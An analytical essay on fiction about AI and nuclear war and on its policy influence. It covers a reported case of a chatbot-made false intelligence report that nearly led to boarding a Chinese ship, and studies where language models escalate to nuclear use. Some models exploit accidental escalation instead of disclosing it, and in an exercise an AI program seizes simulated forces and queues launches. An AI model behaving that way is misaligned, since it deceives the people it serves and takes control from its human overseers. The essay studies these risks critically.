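Both 1964 films about runaway bombers, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, carry a notice stating the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent such events. Other defenders of the system were less careful. Common Dreams, citing The New Yorker, reports that an expert at the Institute for Strategic Studies called *Dr. Strangelove* "impossible on a dozen counts". A former deputy secretary of defense said that no one could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president's approval.

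That denial was misleading at best, because some American commanders already had the advance authority to retaliate that Blair later described. The film's deranged general abuses this kind of authority. The public couldn't check the denial because the arrangement was secret. A rebuttal by people with access to secrets deserves some extra weight because they know more, but less than it seems to deserve, because they may be trying to keep the disputed fact secret.

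In the most recent rebuttal, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency circulated a memo on *A House of Dynamite* in October 2025, a week before the film began streaming. In the film, two American interceptors fail to stop a lone missile. According to Common Dreams, the agency claimed a success rate of 100 per cent for its interceptors, while the Center for Arms Control puts the rate at 55 per cent in carefully controlled tests.

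Both figures could be accurate if they count different tests, since a system with many early failures can have a perfect recent record. Which figure is used makes a large difference to the plot. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting and the two are independent, both miss about 20 per cent of the time (0.45²), whereas at 100 per cent a double miss is impossible. But a short run of successes can't establish a 100 per cent hit rate, because an interceptor that hit only 70 per cent of the time would pass four tests in a row about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). A test is also easier than a surprise attack if the crew know a target is coming.

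So the double miss in the film is unlucky but not far-fetched. The agency's memo also doesn't address the film's main subject, a president facing a warhead of unknown origin while advisers press for an answer. Even excellent interceptors would only make that situation rarer. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes a better objection than the memo does, one Matthew Bunn also makes, that nobody would launch just one missile.

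Officials acted on *WarGames* but mostly disputed the other stories. One reason may be that *WarGames* showed a fault an agency could fix, an open telephone line, and fixing it gave the NSA more to do. *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* suggest that the fault is nuclear deterrence itself, which no defence department could accept. With so few cases, however, chance could explain much of the difference. For example, Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, knew the president's wife.

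### Rules for keeping people in control

None of these responses restricted what a computer could do with nuclear weapons. Governments began making formal commitments about artificial intelligence and launch decisions only in 2022:

| Date | Commitment | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision | A policy that a later administration can change |
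| 2022 | British and French versions | Similar national commitments | Each government's own policy |
| November 2024 | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not a treaty; no means of checking |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Applies only to the United States; Congress can amend it |
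| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution | Possible risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control | Not binding on governments |

The American and Chinese commitment is the least detailed. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that it took a couple of years to obtain and that he wouldn't call it an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. To check that the other is keeping the commitment, each would have to learn how the other's forces use artificial intelligence, which both keep secret.

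In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (June 2026), the political scientist Peter Singer still cited the statement and Section 1638 as barriers to automated launch, though he accepted that governments could change or ignore such rules. He also thinks Biden and Xi gave up very little, because no leader would ever consider handing over the decision to launch. That goes too far, since the Soviets apparently designed an automatic trigger for Perimeter before deciding against it. The promise therefore has some value, even if neither president was tempted to automate launch.

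Vaddi and Chris McGuire, then a fellow official, name no film when they describe how the American commitment came about, though Vaddi mentions *WarGames* and *Terminator 2* as part of the long background to the subject. McGuire starts with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which recommended restrictions in 2021. That year McGuire suggested a commitment at the White House. He recalls Pentagon officials finding the idea odd and asking why anyone would let a computer make that decision. He says the sentence got into the 2022 review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

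This is one participant's memory, and people don't always know where their ideas come from. Decades of films may have made a ban on automated launch seem obviously right to the public, and so easy for a politician to support. But that influence would be very hard to detect, and the claim is much weaker than the one for NSDD-145, where a president saw a film and asked about it four days later. No comparable record is known for the rules on artificial intelligence.

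### *WarGames* against the Pentagon

In 2026 *WarGames* came up again in an argument about military computers, this time as a reproach. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that such weapons couldn't match the judgment of trained soldiers, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the government should be free to use the software as it wished. He threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts and declare the company a supply-chain risk.

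Rolling Stone's *Hat niemand „WarGames“ gesehen?* (German for "Has nobody seen *WarGames*?") compares Hegseth's position with that of McKittrick, the official in the film who wants to take people out of the missile silos. It jokes that Hegseth and his circle must have stopped watching after 15 minutes, before the plan goes wrong. It also retells Reagan's question as a lesson in how a government should respond.

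The comparison works for the general issue of replacing human judgment to gain speed or obedience, but it is misleading about what the two sides disagreed over. Rolling Stone says "fully autonomous weapons" include thermonuclear ones, but the passages it quotes from Amodei don't mention nuclear weapons, and Hegseth was demanding freedom to use a product, not proposing to let it launch missiles. Reagan's officials also read the film as a warning about people breaking into military computers, whereas Hegseth's critics read it as a warning about putting a computer in charge.

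## Does military AI today fail as the stories predict?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over what software might do without a person's approval. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot that could only answer an analyst's questions, CNN reported on 18 September. As in the stories about false warnings, forces moved because people believed a false report, though nobody had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

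### A false report in the standard format

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews gives a detailed summary of CNN's account:

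1. An analyst at Special Operations Command took intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and entered it into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
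4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake.

Nearly all of this comes from people CNN did not name. The summaries also differ slightly. Ynetnews attributes the advanced preparations to four sources, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four and the armed boarding party to two.

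| Part of the account | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were ready to board | Two or four anonymous sources, depending on the summary |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One anonymous source |
| The ship's real cargo and destination | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unknown |
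| What checks the report passed before forces moved | Unknown |

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so only the sources' account shows outsiders that the chatbot was wrong. If the operation was called off as the sources described, that decision supports their account.

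Some retellings make the incident more dramatic. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack on the ship, though the sources described a boarding. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* calls the weapons components "nuclear arms". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. A boarding could have led to shooting between two nuclear powers, which is alarming. But extinction would have required both governments to keep escalating, and the boarding party would probably have discovered fairly soon that the cargo didn't match the report.

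Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later called for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they also cited a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data, but that the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign instead blame people for the Minab strike, which killed more than 150. The survivors in *Limbo* blamed computers for a war that people had chosen, and a real military could also find that excuse useful.

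### What the officers trusted

The chatbot had no authority over any ship or aircraft. Its mistake reached people with that authority because it arrived in a format they were used to believing. False attacks spread the same way in *Fail-Safe*, where a code in the cockpit matches the one the pilots carry, and at NORAD in 1979, where a test scenario appeared on the regular warning display. In all three cases, the recipients could see that the message had the right form, but they couldn't tell from the form where the content had come from.

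Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer. It explains the officers' behaviour less well, because they apparently thought they were relying on a colleague and learned of the AI only when somebody checked. That belief could have made them more trusting, since people in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment deferred more often to a well-trained human analyst than to a well-trained AI.

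A label would have shown that the attacks in *WarGames* and at NORAD were simulated. The chatbot drew a wrong conclusion from real intelligence, so nobody could have labelled the conclusion false in advance. A label saying that AI had identified the cargo would still have helped, especially if it had cited the original manifest so that readers could check the identification against it.

Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and standards. One source said this was not the only such error but gave no number, so it is impossible to tell whether the incident was typical.

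The officers had more time than they would in a missile attack, since a ship takes hours or days to reach port. But while officers can normally check a missile warning against a second sensor, radar can't disprove a report about what is inside a ship. Somebody has to decide to check the report, and in this case nobody did until the aircraft were already flying.

### Language models play the leaders

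Misidentifying a cargo is an error of fact, but researchers have also studied what language models, the programs behind chatbots, recommend during a crisis. Their experiments use commercial models, which may be close to what the military has. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI after cancelling its contract for Anthropic's Claude, and both companies' models appear in the newer experiments.

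Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early study in 2024, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises its set-up. Five models played eight nations through a simulated 14-day crisis that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral scenario. For each move, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons, and no pattern predicted when a model would escalate.

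Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed a longer contest for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match it. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

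The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that had escalated further gained "territory", which stood for any kind of advantage, in proportion to the gap in escalation. A large enough lead in territory ended the game. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline, when the side with more territory won.

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. These are the shares of those 14 in which it reached each level:

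| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" or above | Strategic threat or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent, but this may be too high. The count includes every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including two that only threaten to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat when nobody had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those came from three separate games in which nobody ever used a nuclear weapon, the number with actual use would fall to 17, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

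No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats didn't work very well, since opponents reduced their own escalation after only a quarter of the nuclear-level actions.

### An accident that nobody explains

Payne's game has an accident mechanism that is closer to *Fail-Safe* than to *WarGames*. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when it chose a lesser nuclear action and the game raised it to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

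Payne's models could have explained their accidents in a public statement, as the president in *Fail-Safe* does by telephone. In the passages Payne quotes, all three instead looked for an advantage in the misunderstanding. Gemini, for example, planned to benefit from seeming more reckless than it was. Payne selected these quotations, so they don't show how often a model admitted an accident.

One of Payne's scenarios also resembles the stories about false warnings, though Payne doesn't present it that way. In the briefing, intelligence agencies have "high confidence" that the opponent is about to launch a massive nuclear strike, and whoever hesitates faces annihilation. Both players appear to receive the same briefing. If so, each was warned about an opponent who had not yet chosen anything, and both warnings were false when the game began. Gemini reached all-out nuclear war by the fourth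 turn of this scenario.

But the models could not find out that the warning was false. They had no radar to consult and no base to telephone, and according to their briefing, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". General Beringer would also have struggled to prevent a war under those rules. The scenario shows how a model may act on a warning it has to accept, but not whether it would question a doubtful one.

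### How much comes from the rules?

Payne's rules reward escalation by giving territory to the side that escalates further. Every concession is therefore penalized, which makes it less surprising that no model made one. Some briefings also openly encourage the use of nuclear weapons. The briefing on an enemy strike calls for "decisive nuclear action", and another says that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Claude cited its "role as aggressor" as a reason to press its advantage. A model playing an aggressive leader may behave differently from one advising a real leader.

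The two states are loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, led by a young, Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable party boss. Payne accepts that this might prompt the models to imitate the Cold War, but answers that they behaved very differently from one another under the same briefings. That is a good argument that the briefings didn't determine everything, but they could still have made all three models more aggressive.

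GPT-5.2 changed most when it had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline, and it won none of the former but 75 per cent of the latter. This suggests a parallel with *A House of Dynamite*, in which short deadlines push the characters towards retaliation. But the games with deadlines used different crises, including the supposed enemy strike, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios.

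The sample is also small. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but even if its true rate were 19 per cent, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of that result (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, as Payne expected.

Payne also had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players in 2024, in a US–China crisis game without nuclear options. Payne writes that they found the models significantly more aggressive than human experts, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes them as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive".

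### The same question, asked five times

A larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had much less alarming results on nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the team varied the country the model advised and the wording of the question. They asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

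In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

Much of the contrast with Payne comes from what each study counts. Payne counts whole games, in which the two players together made about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of Payne's 81 to 95 per cent presumably reflects the different models, the pressure in the briefings and the rewards for escalating.

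Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

Asking a model again can reveal this kind of instability, but it can't confirm that an answer is right. Five matching answers from one model can all share the same error, as warning screens can when one simulation feeds them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

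The recommendations also varied by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and use made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea and 10 per cent of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some models mentioned China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The multiple-choice format has no option to ask for more information, which is what saves the world in *WarGames*. In a small follow-up, the team added "none of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually by combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them. These results therefore show what models prefer once they have accepted the facts of a crisis, but they give very little evidence of whether a model would notice that the facts were wrong, which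 is what a story about a false warning depends on.

### Have the models learned from the films?

Language models are trained on enormous collections of human writing, which presumably include plot summaries, scripts and arguments about *WarGames*. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested whether fiction in the training data influences the models' choices. Payne suggests that Cold War strategic writing, which often treated small nuclear weapons as usable, may have made the models more likely to use them. Payne also wonders whether the human taboo against nuclear weapons rests partly on fear that a model may not inherit, including the fear that stories of apocalypse arouse. If so, a model could be trained on these stories without being restrained by them as people are.

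*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* comes closest to this question by examining whether cultural associations in a particular language can strengthen restraint. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Earlier research might have suggested the reverse, because it found that prompts in languages other than English could bypass a model's safety training. Japanese works about Hiroshima and Nagasaki could explain the difference, but they include history, journalism and survivors' testimony as well as novels and films. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it. They can't do this with the commercial models, whose makers don't disclose their training data.

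### Is a human decision enough?

Defenders of present policy can reply that none of these models will ever command a missile. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American law requires such control in Section 1638, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024. With people in control, a machine's wrong answer is only advice, which they can reject.

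The argument is sound for actions the machine takes itself. The Chinese ship incident offers some support, because people still had to carry out the boarding, and somebody found the mistake in the time this took. A system that could send out a boarding party by itself might not have left enough time to find it.

Much depends, however, on whether the person can tell that the advice is wrong. In the ship incident, people were formally in control throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent out the answer, and officers read it and gave orders. The response to the false report still went as far as putting aircraft in the air.

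People appear to check chatbots' answers less than they should. Wharton business school research described by Defense One (2026) found that users spend less and less time examining the answers, and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Trained intelligence officers may do better than ordinary users, but veteran officials told CNN that younger analysts seem more inclined to trust these tools, and that AI is adding to the pressure to publish quickly.

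Speed can let more errors through even if AI makes no more mistakes per report than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts write 1,000 reports a month and 1 per cent are seriously wrong. Reviewers examine all 1,000 and catch nine errors in ten, so one bad report gets through. If AI lets the analysts write 5,000 reports but the reviewers can still examine only 1,000, 41 bad reports get through. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to an error as serious as the one about the ship, there would have been dozens of such errors.

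An intelligence error of this kind could also make a later false alarm more dangerous, even if the warning system is unaffected and the president keeps sole launch authority. In the earlier example, an attack has a one-in-a-million chance before any alarm, and a single alarm raises this to only 0.1 per cent. Suppose an intelligence report that the enemy is preparing to strike arrives first. Officers who think such a report would appear by mistake one time in 1,000 should then put the chance of attack at 50 per cent when an alarm sounds. If AI has made false reports ten times as common without their knowledge, the correct figure is about 9 per cent.

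Intelligence agencies may still have good reason to use AI. A program of the kind O'Brien described could have warned President Kennedy about the nuclear cargo bound for Cuba. In 2026 a chatbot got almost the same task wrong with a Chinese ship. But human analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots, and nobody has published a comparison of error rates. A tool that reports more real shipments than false ones could be worth having if somebody checks its findings in time.

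In their letter, the senators ask for standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence, which no agency could guarantee. A more achievable rule would require each report to identify the findings that came from AI and link them to the original evidence, which a second analyst would have to read before forces move. In the ship incident, that analyst would have had to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest before the aircraft took off.

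## Is fiction a sound way to argue about AI and nuclear war?

*WarGames* was made to entertain, and its effect on policy was a by-product. Other writers write about fictional nuclear wars to persuade governments or train officials. Their stories should be held to a stricter standard than a thriller, because the writers want readers to act on them.

### A war with references

*Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 short film by the Future of Life Institute, has a long written backstory. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, added notes and references to the backstory's timeline so readers can check each step.

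In the backstory, the American military buys a decision support program called TLDR in 2027. Its makers train it until its advice closely matches that of a team of experts, and it does well in several minor incidents. China builds a similar program. On 26 October 2032, in American mountain time, the war unfolds like this:

1. At 2:18 a.m. a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR identifies it correctly and offers several responses, and Taiwanese commanders choose to shoot it down.
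2. Chinese commanders, who have been looking for an excuse to test an AI hacking program, release it into Taiwan's network. It gets into the American nuclear command system through a connection that Washington has denied exists, with the help of a fax to a machine in Nebraska.
3. Each side's software detects the other's precautions and responds with its own. In less than half a minute, American missile defences go on higher alert and China's mobile missiles start to move.
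4. TLDR receives data unlike anything in its training and recommends DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert. Officers accept this almost as if it were an order.
5. The Chinese program recommends that underwater drones move closer to the American submarines they are following. The USS *Nebraska* fires a decoy torpedo at one of them. The drone blows itself up to avoid capture, and the explosion sinks the submarine.
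6. The president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan believes that a war has begun and fires 34 conventional cruise missiles at the mainland.
7. China takes these for nuclear missiles and the start of a first strike. It begins launching 376 warheads at 3:51 a.m., and the United States responds four minutes later.

People approve most of the harmful steps in this story, and no program launches a nuclear missile or has the goal of starting a war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’*, an article that accompanied the film, calls this the most realistic way for people to lose control of AI, by giving control away while believing they still have it.

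It is a misreading story, but a more difficult one than *WarGames* because the hacking, the sinking and the sabotage really happen. Each government mostly knows what the other has done but misunderstands why, so a telephone call to an American base would not settle anything. As in *Fail-Safe*, the leaders need an explanation from the enemy that they can believe, but they have no channel that either side trusts.

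The references support some links much better than others:

| Link | What the institute can point to | What it invents |
|---|---|---|
| An AI adviser in the command system | A real Pentagon programme to connect all the services in one network | The company, its program and the program's good record |
| The reaction to the stray drone | A 2022 study suggesting that strategists forgive an opponent's AI errors less readily than human ones | The malfunction and the decision to shoot |
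| The break-in at nuclear command | Research on cyberattacks against such systems | The hidden connection and the fax |
| The sunken submarine | Reports on military drones and AI in weapons | A secret Chinese fleet that can follow American submarines |
| The disabled warheads | Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment | An attack that works on 176 warheads within about an hour |
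| China's launch | Studies of Chinese views on escalation and estimates of China's arsenal | China's move to launch on warning, and American missiles in Taiwan that could carry nuclear warheads |

Most of the references support the individual elements of the stories but not the links between them. Stuxnet proved that software can wreck nuclear equipment, but its makers had years to prepare. One important link is a Chinese belief that the United States would ready its missile defences early in a first strike, although American plans supposedly leave this until late. Both sets of plans are secret, so nobody outside the two militaries can check this.

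A citation can also make a doubtful number look established. In the backstory, world food production falls to 27 per cent of its old level and nearly 8 billion people starve. The 2022 study that the institute cites estimated more than 5 billion deaths, for a larger war between the United States and Russia. The remaining food would also feed roughly two billion people if it reached them.

### The flash war that keeps moving

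James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, opens his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) with a similar war. His earlier *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) gives a version with a timetable. At 6:30 a.m. a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. By 7:20 an American advisory program has detected Chinese missile launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber. A Chinese program classifies a rise in American military communications as a sign of a coming attack and recommends a conventional strike on American bases, including Guam. Chinese leaders authorise the strike at 7:50. Five minutes later the American program recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions of people die, and the programs' designers can't fully explain the advice.

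The American program was meant for non-lethal work such as logistics, and Johnson doesn't explain how it came to recommend nuclear strikes. His dates also conflict, since leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December 2025 but the timetable is for 14 June. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, moved both dates to 2030 and kept the contradiction. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, lengthened the war from about an hour and a half to 48 hours. The scenario also gets Taiwan's politics wrong. In the 2022 version, President Tsai wins a third term, though Taiwan's constitution allows only two. In the 2024 version, President Lai wins an election in early 2030, when none is due.

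These slips would matter more in a forecast. Johnson says he wants to illustrate and test assumptions, not predict, and a story can do that even if it names the wrong president. But in the 2024 article he claims that his scenarios "expand the existing evidentiary base" for the view that small clashes between nuclear powers can get out of control. The scenarios can't add evidence for this view, because he wrote them to end in nuclear use. He concedes elsewhere in the article that the method relies on unfalsifiable hypotheses.

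Johnson's war and *Artificial Escalation* have a lot in common, including Taiwan, a mishap with an unmanned craft, two advisory programs and leaders who follow their advice. They are not independent evidence, though, because Johnson and the institute cite some of the same research, including a 2018 RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, and people who read the same reports tend to imagine similar wars.

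### A scenario without AI, and an exercise with too much

Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) doesn't depend on AI. North Korea attacks the United States without warning. The American missiles fired in response have to fly over Russia, nobody can reach the Russian president, and Russia's warning system shows the missiles heading for Russia. He launches, and the war lasts 72 minutes. The story is partly about a misread warning, because the missiles are real but Russia is mistaken about their target.

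*How Annie Jacobsen mapped out 'Nuclear War'* (Slayton, 2024) reports that Jacobsen, an investigative journalist, interviewed dozens of weapons designers, former commanders and other experts. The Arms Control Association emphasises that the plot of her book, *Nuclear War*, rests on real policies, including sole presidential authority and launch on warning. But Global Security Review complains that she treats an invented scenario as fact and needs unlikely errors to make it work.

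Both reviews can be right. Experts could confirm the route that American missiles would take, but not that Moscow would not answer the telephone. The book is most useful where it identifies a choice. A president who understood the problem with the route could wait or retaliate from a submarine in the Pacific.

Slayton asked whether officials, or someone like Petrov, could stop such a sequence. Jacobsen cited Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise, in reply. Paul Bracken, who took part, has written that all its scenarios ended in disaster, and Jacobsen called this her "north star". But one exercise, most of it still secret, can't establish that every nuclear war would escalate without limit. Its players, like the language models in Payne's games, were responding to rules and briefings written by people.

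Bunk's review *Slave to the Bomb* describes history as more frightening than Jacobsen's plot. Truman considered using atomic weapons in Korea, Nixon proposed using them in Vietnam, and Carter seriously considered using them if the Soviet Union invaded Iran. These cases show better than any scenario how often leaders have thought about using nuclear weapons first, but they are not evidence about false alarms.

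In Red Horizon, a crisis exercise at Harvard, up to 70 senior people from government, the military and industry play the United States, China, Russia and NATO. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes a 2018 exercise in which the American team's monitoring system crashed and an AI program took over the American forces with the goal of winning. When the screens came back, every American land-based and submarine missile had a target in Russia or China and a clock was counting down from fifty. A specialist cancelled the launches one by one with a mouse and finished with about five seconds left.

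The Davis Center's account does not make clear whether the organisers had planned this. If the crash was genuine, the program made the same error as WOPR by trying to win without understanding what a launch would mean. But that is evidence only about game software, which controlled no real missiles and whose designers had set winning as its goal. The players' reactions are more informative. They immediately wondered whether the Russians and Chinese could see the launches and how to tell them it was a mistake. The other teams had noticed nothing and learned of the launches only in the final discussion. Officials who have been through those fifty seconds have good reason to set up a channel for such messages in advance.

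### Evidence that never happened

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the best-known case against arguing from stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had noticed that people responded to the subject by asking, "Didn't AI lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They didn't believe the film, but they treated it like a historical case. He admits to doing the same. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character didn't exist.

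Part of his objection is that storytellers choose events for dramatic value. Even a writer who tried to be accurate would have to commit to one course of events. He parodies the alternative with a hero who creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar.

He also thinks that stories do harm by influencing which question people start with. In the mathematical sense, a bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If a prediction as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, narrowing them down to four takes 98 bits of evidence. A person who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has singled out that plot without nearly all of the evidence needed to do so.

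This objection applies to *Artificial Escalation* even though the institute chose its events more carefully than a screenwriter would. If a reader gives each of the seven steps above an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 21 per cent chance (0.8⁷). At 50 per cent each, it has less than a 1 per cent chance. Most of the steps also contain several events, all of which would have to happen.

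Readers don't usually notice that a story becomes less probable as it gains details. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

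But a kind of event can be likely even if each story of how it happens is unlikely, as Brians pointed out about novels such as *Fail-Safe*. If there were 500 separate routes to an accidental war, each with a chance of one in 10,000 a year, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 5 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent if there were only five. A writer who describes one route, even in perfect detail, doesn't tell us how many others there are or how likely any of them is.

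A story can show at most that a sequence of events is conceivable, and only if each step holds up when checked. *Fail-Safe* held up badly when critics such as Hook examined its safety procedures. Being conceivable is a low standard, but it is sometimes enough. In 1980, Harold Brown suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of irreversible action on ambiguous computer data. One sound counterexample refutes such a claim, even if the events never happen, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend to prevent them.

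### The wrong machine?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four matching pairs. One pair joins the hope that AI will help its owners dominate their enemies to the fear that it will rise against its owners. Skynet fits this pair, but a story about a computer that mistakes a false warning for an attack doesn't fit it well, because the machine may stay obedient to the end.

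Some readers still mistake obedient machines for rebellious or independent ones. Stratheia's review of Johnson's book describes the flash war as the result of trusting AI to make fully autonomous decisions about nuclear weapons. But in the version Johnson published in 2022, political leaders authorise the nuclear exchange, and investigators find that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. The reviewer in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) avoided this confusion and understood that the danger in the story remains even if AI never controls a nuclear weapon.

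Singer argues that films about AI starting a nuclear war draw money and attention away from the dangers of arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to decide. As evidence that armed forces want AI for other things, he cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But a government would be unlikely to publish a request for its most secret system, which weakens this evidence. He also lists many organisations that fund research on AI and nuclear war, but gives no figures for what the other dangers receive, so he hasn't shown that films diverted the money.

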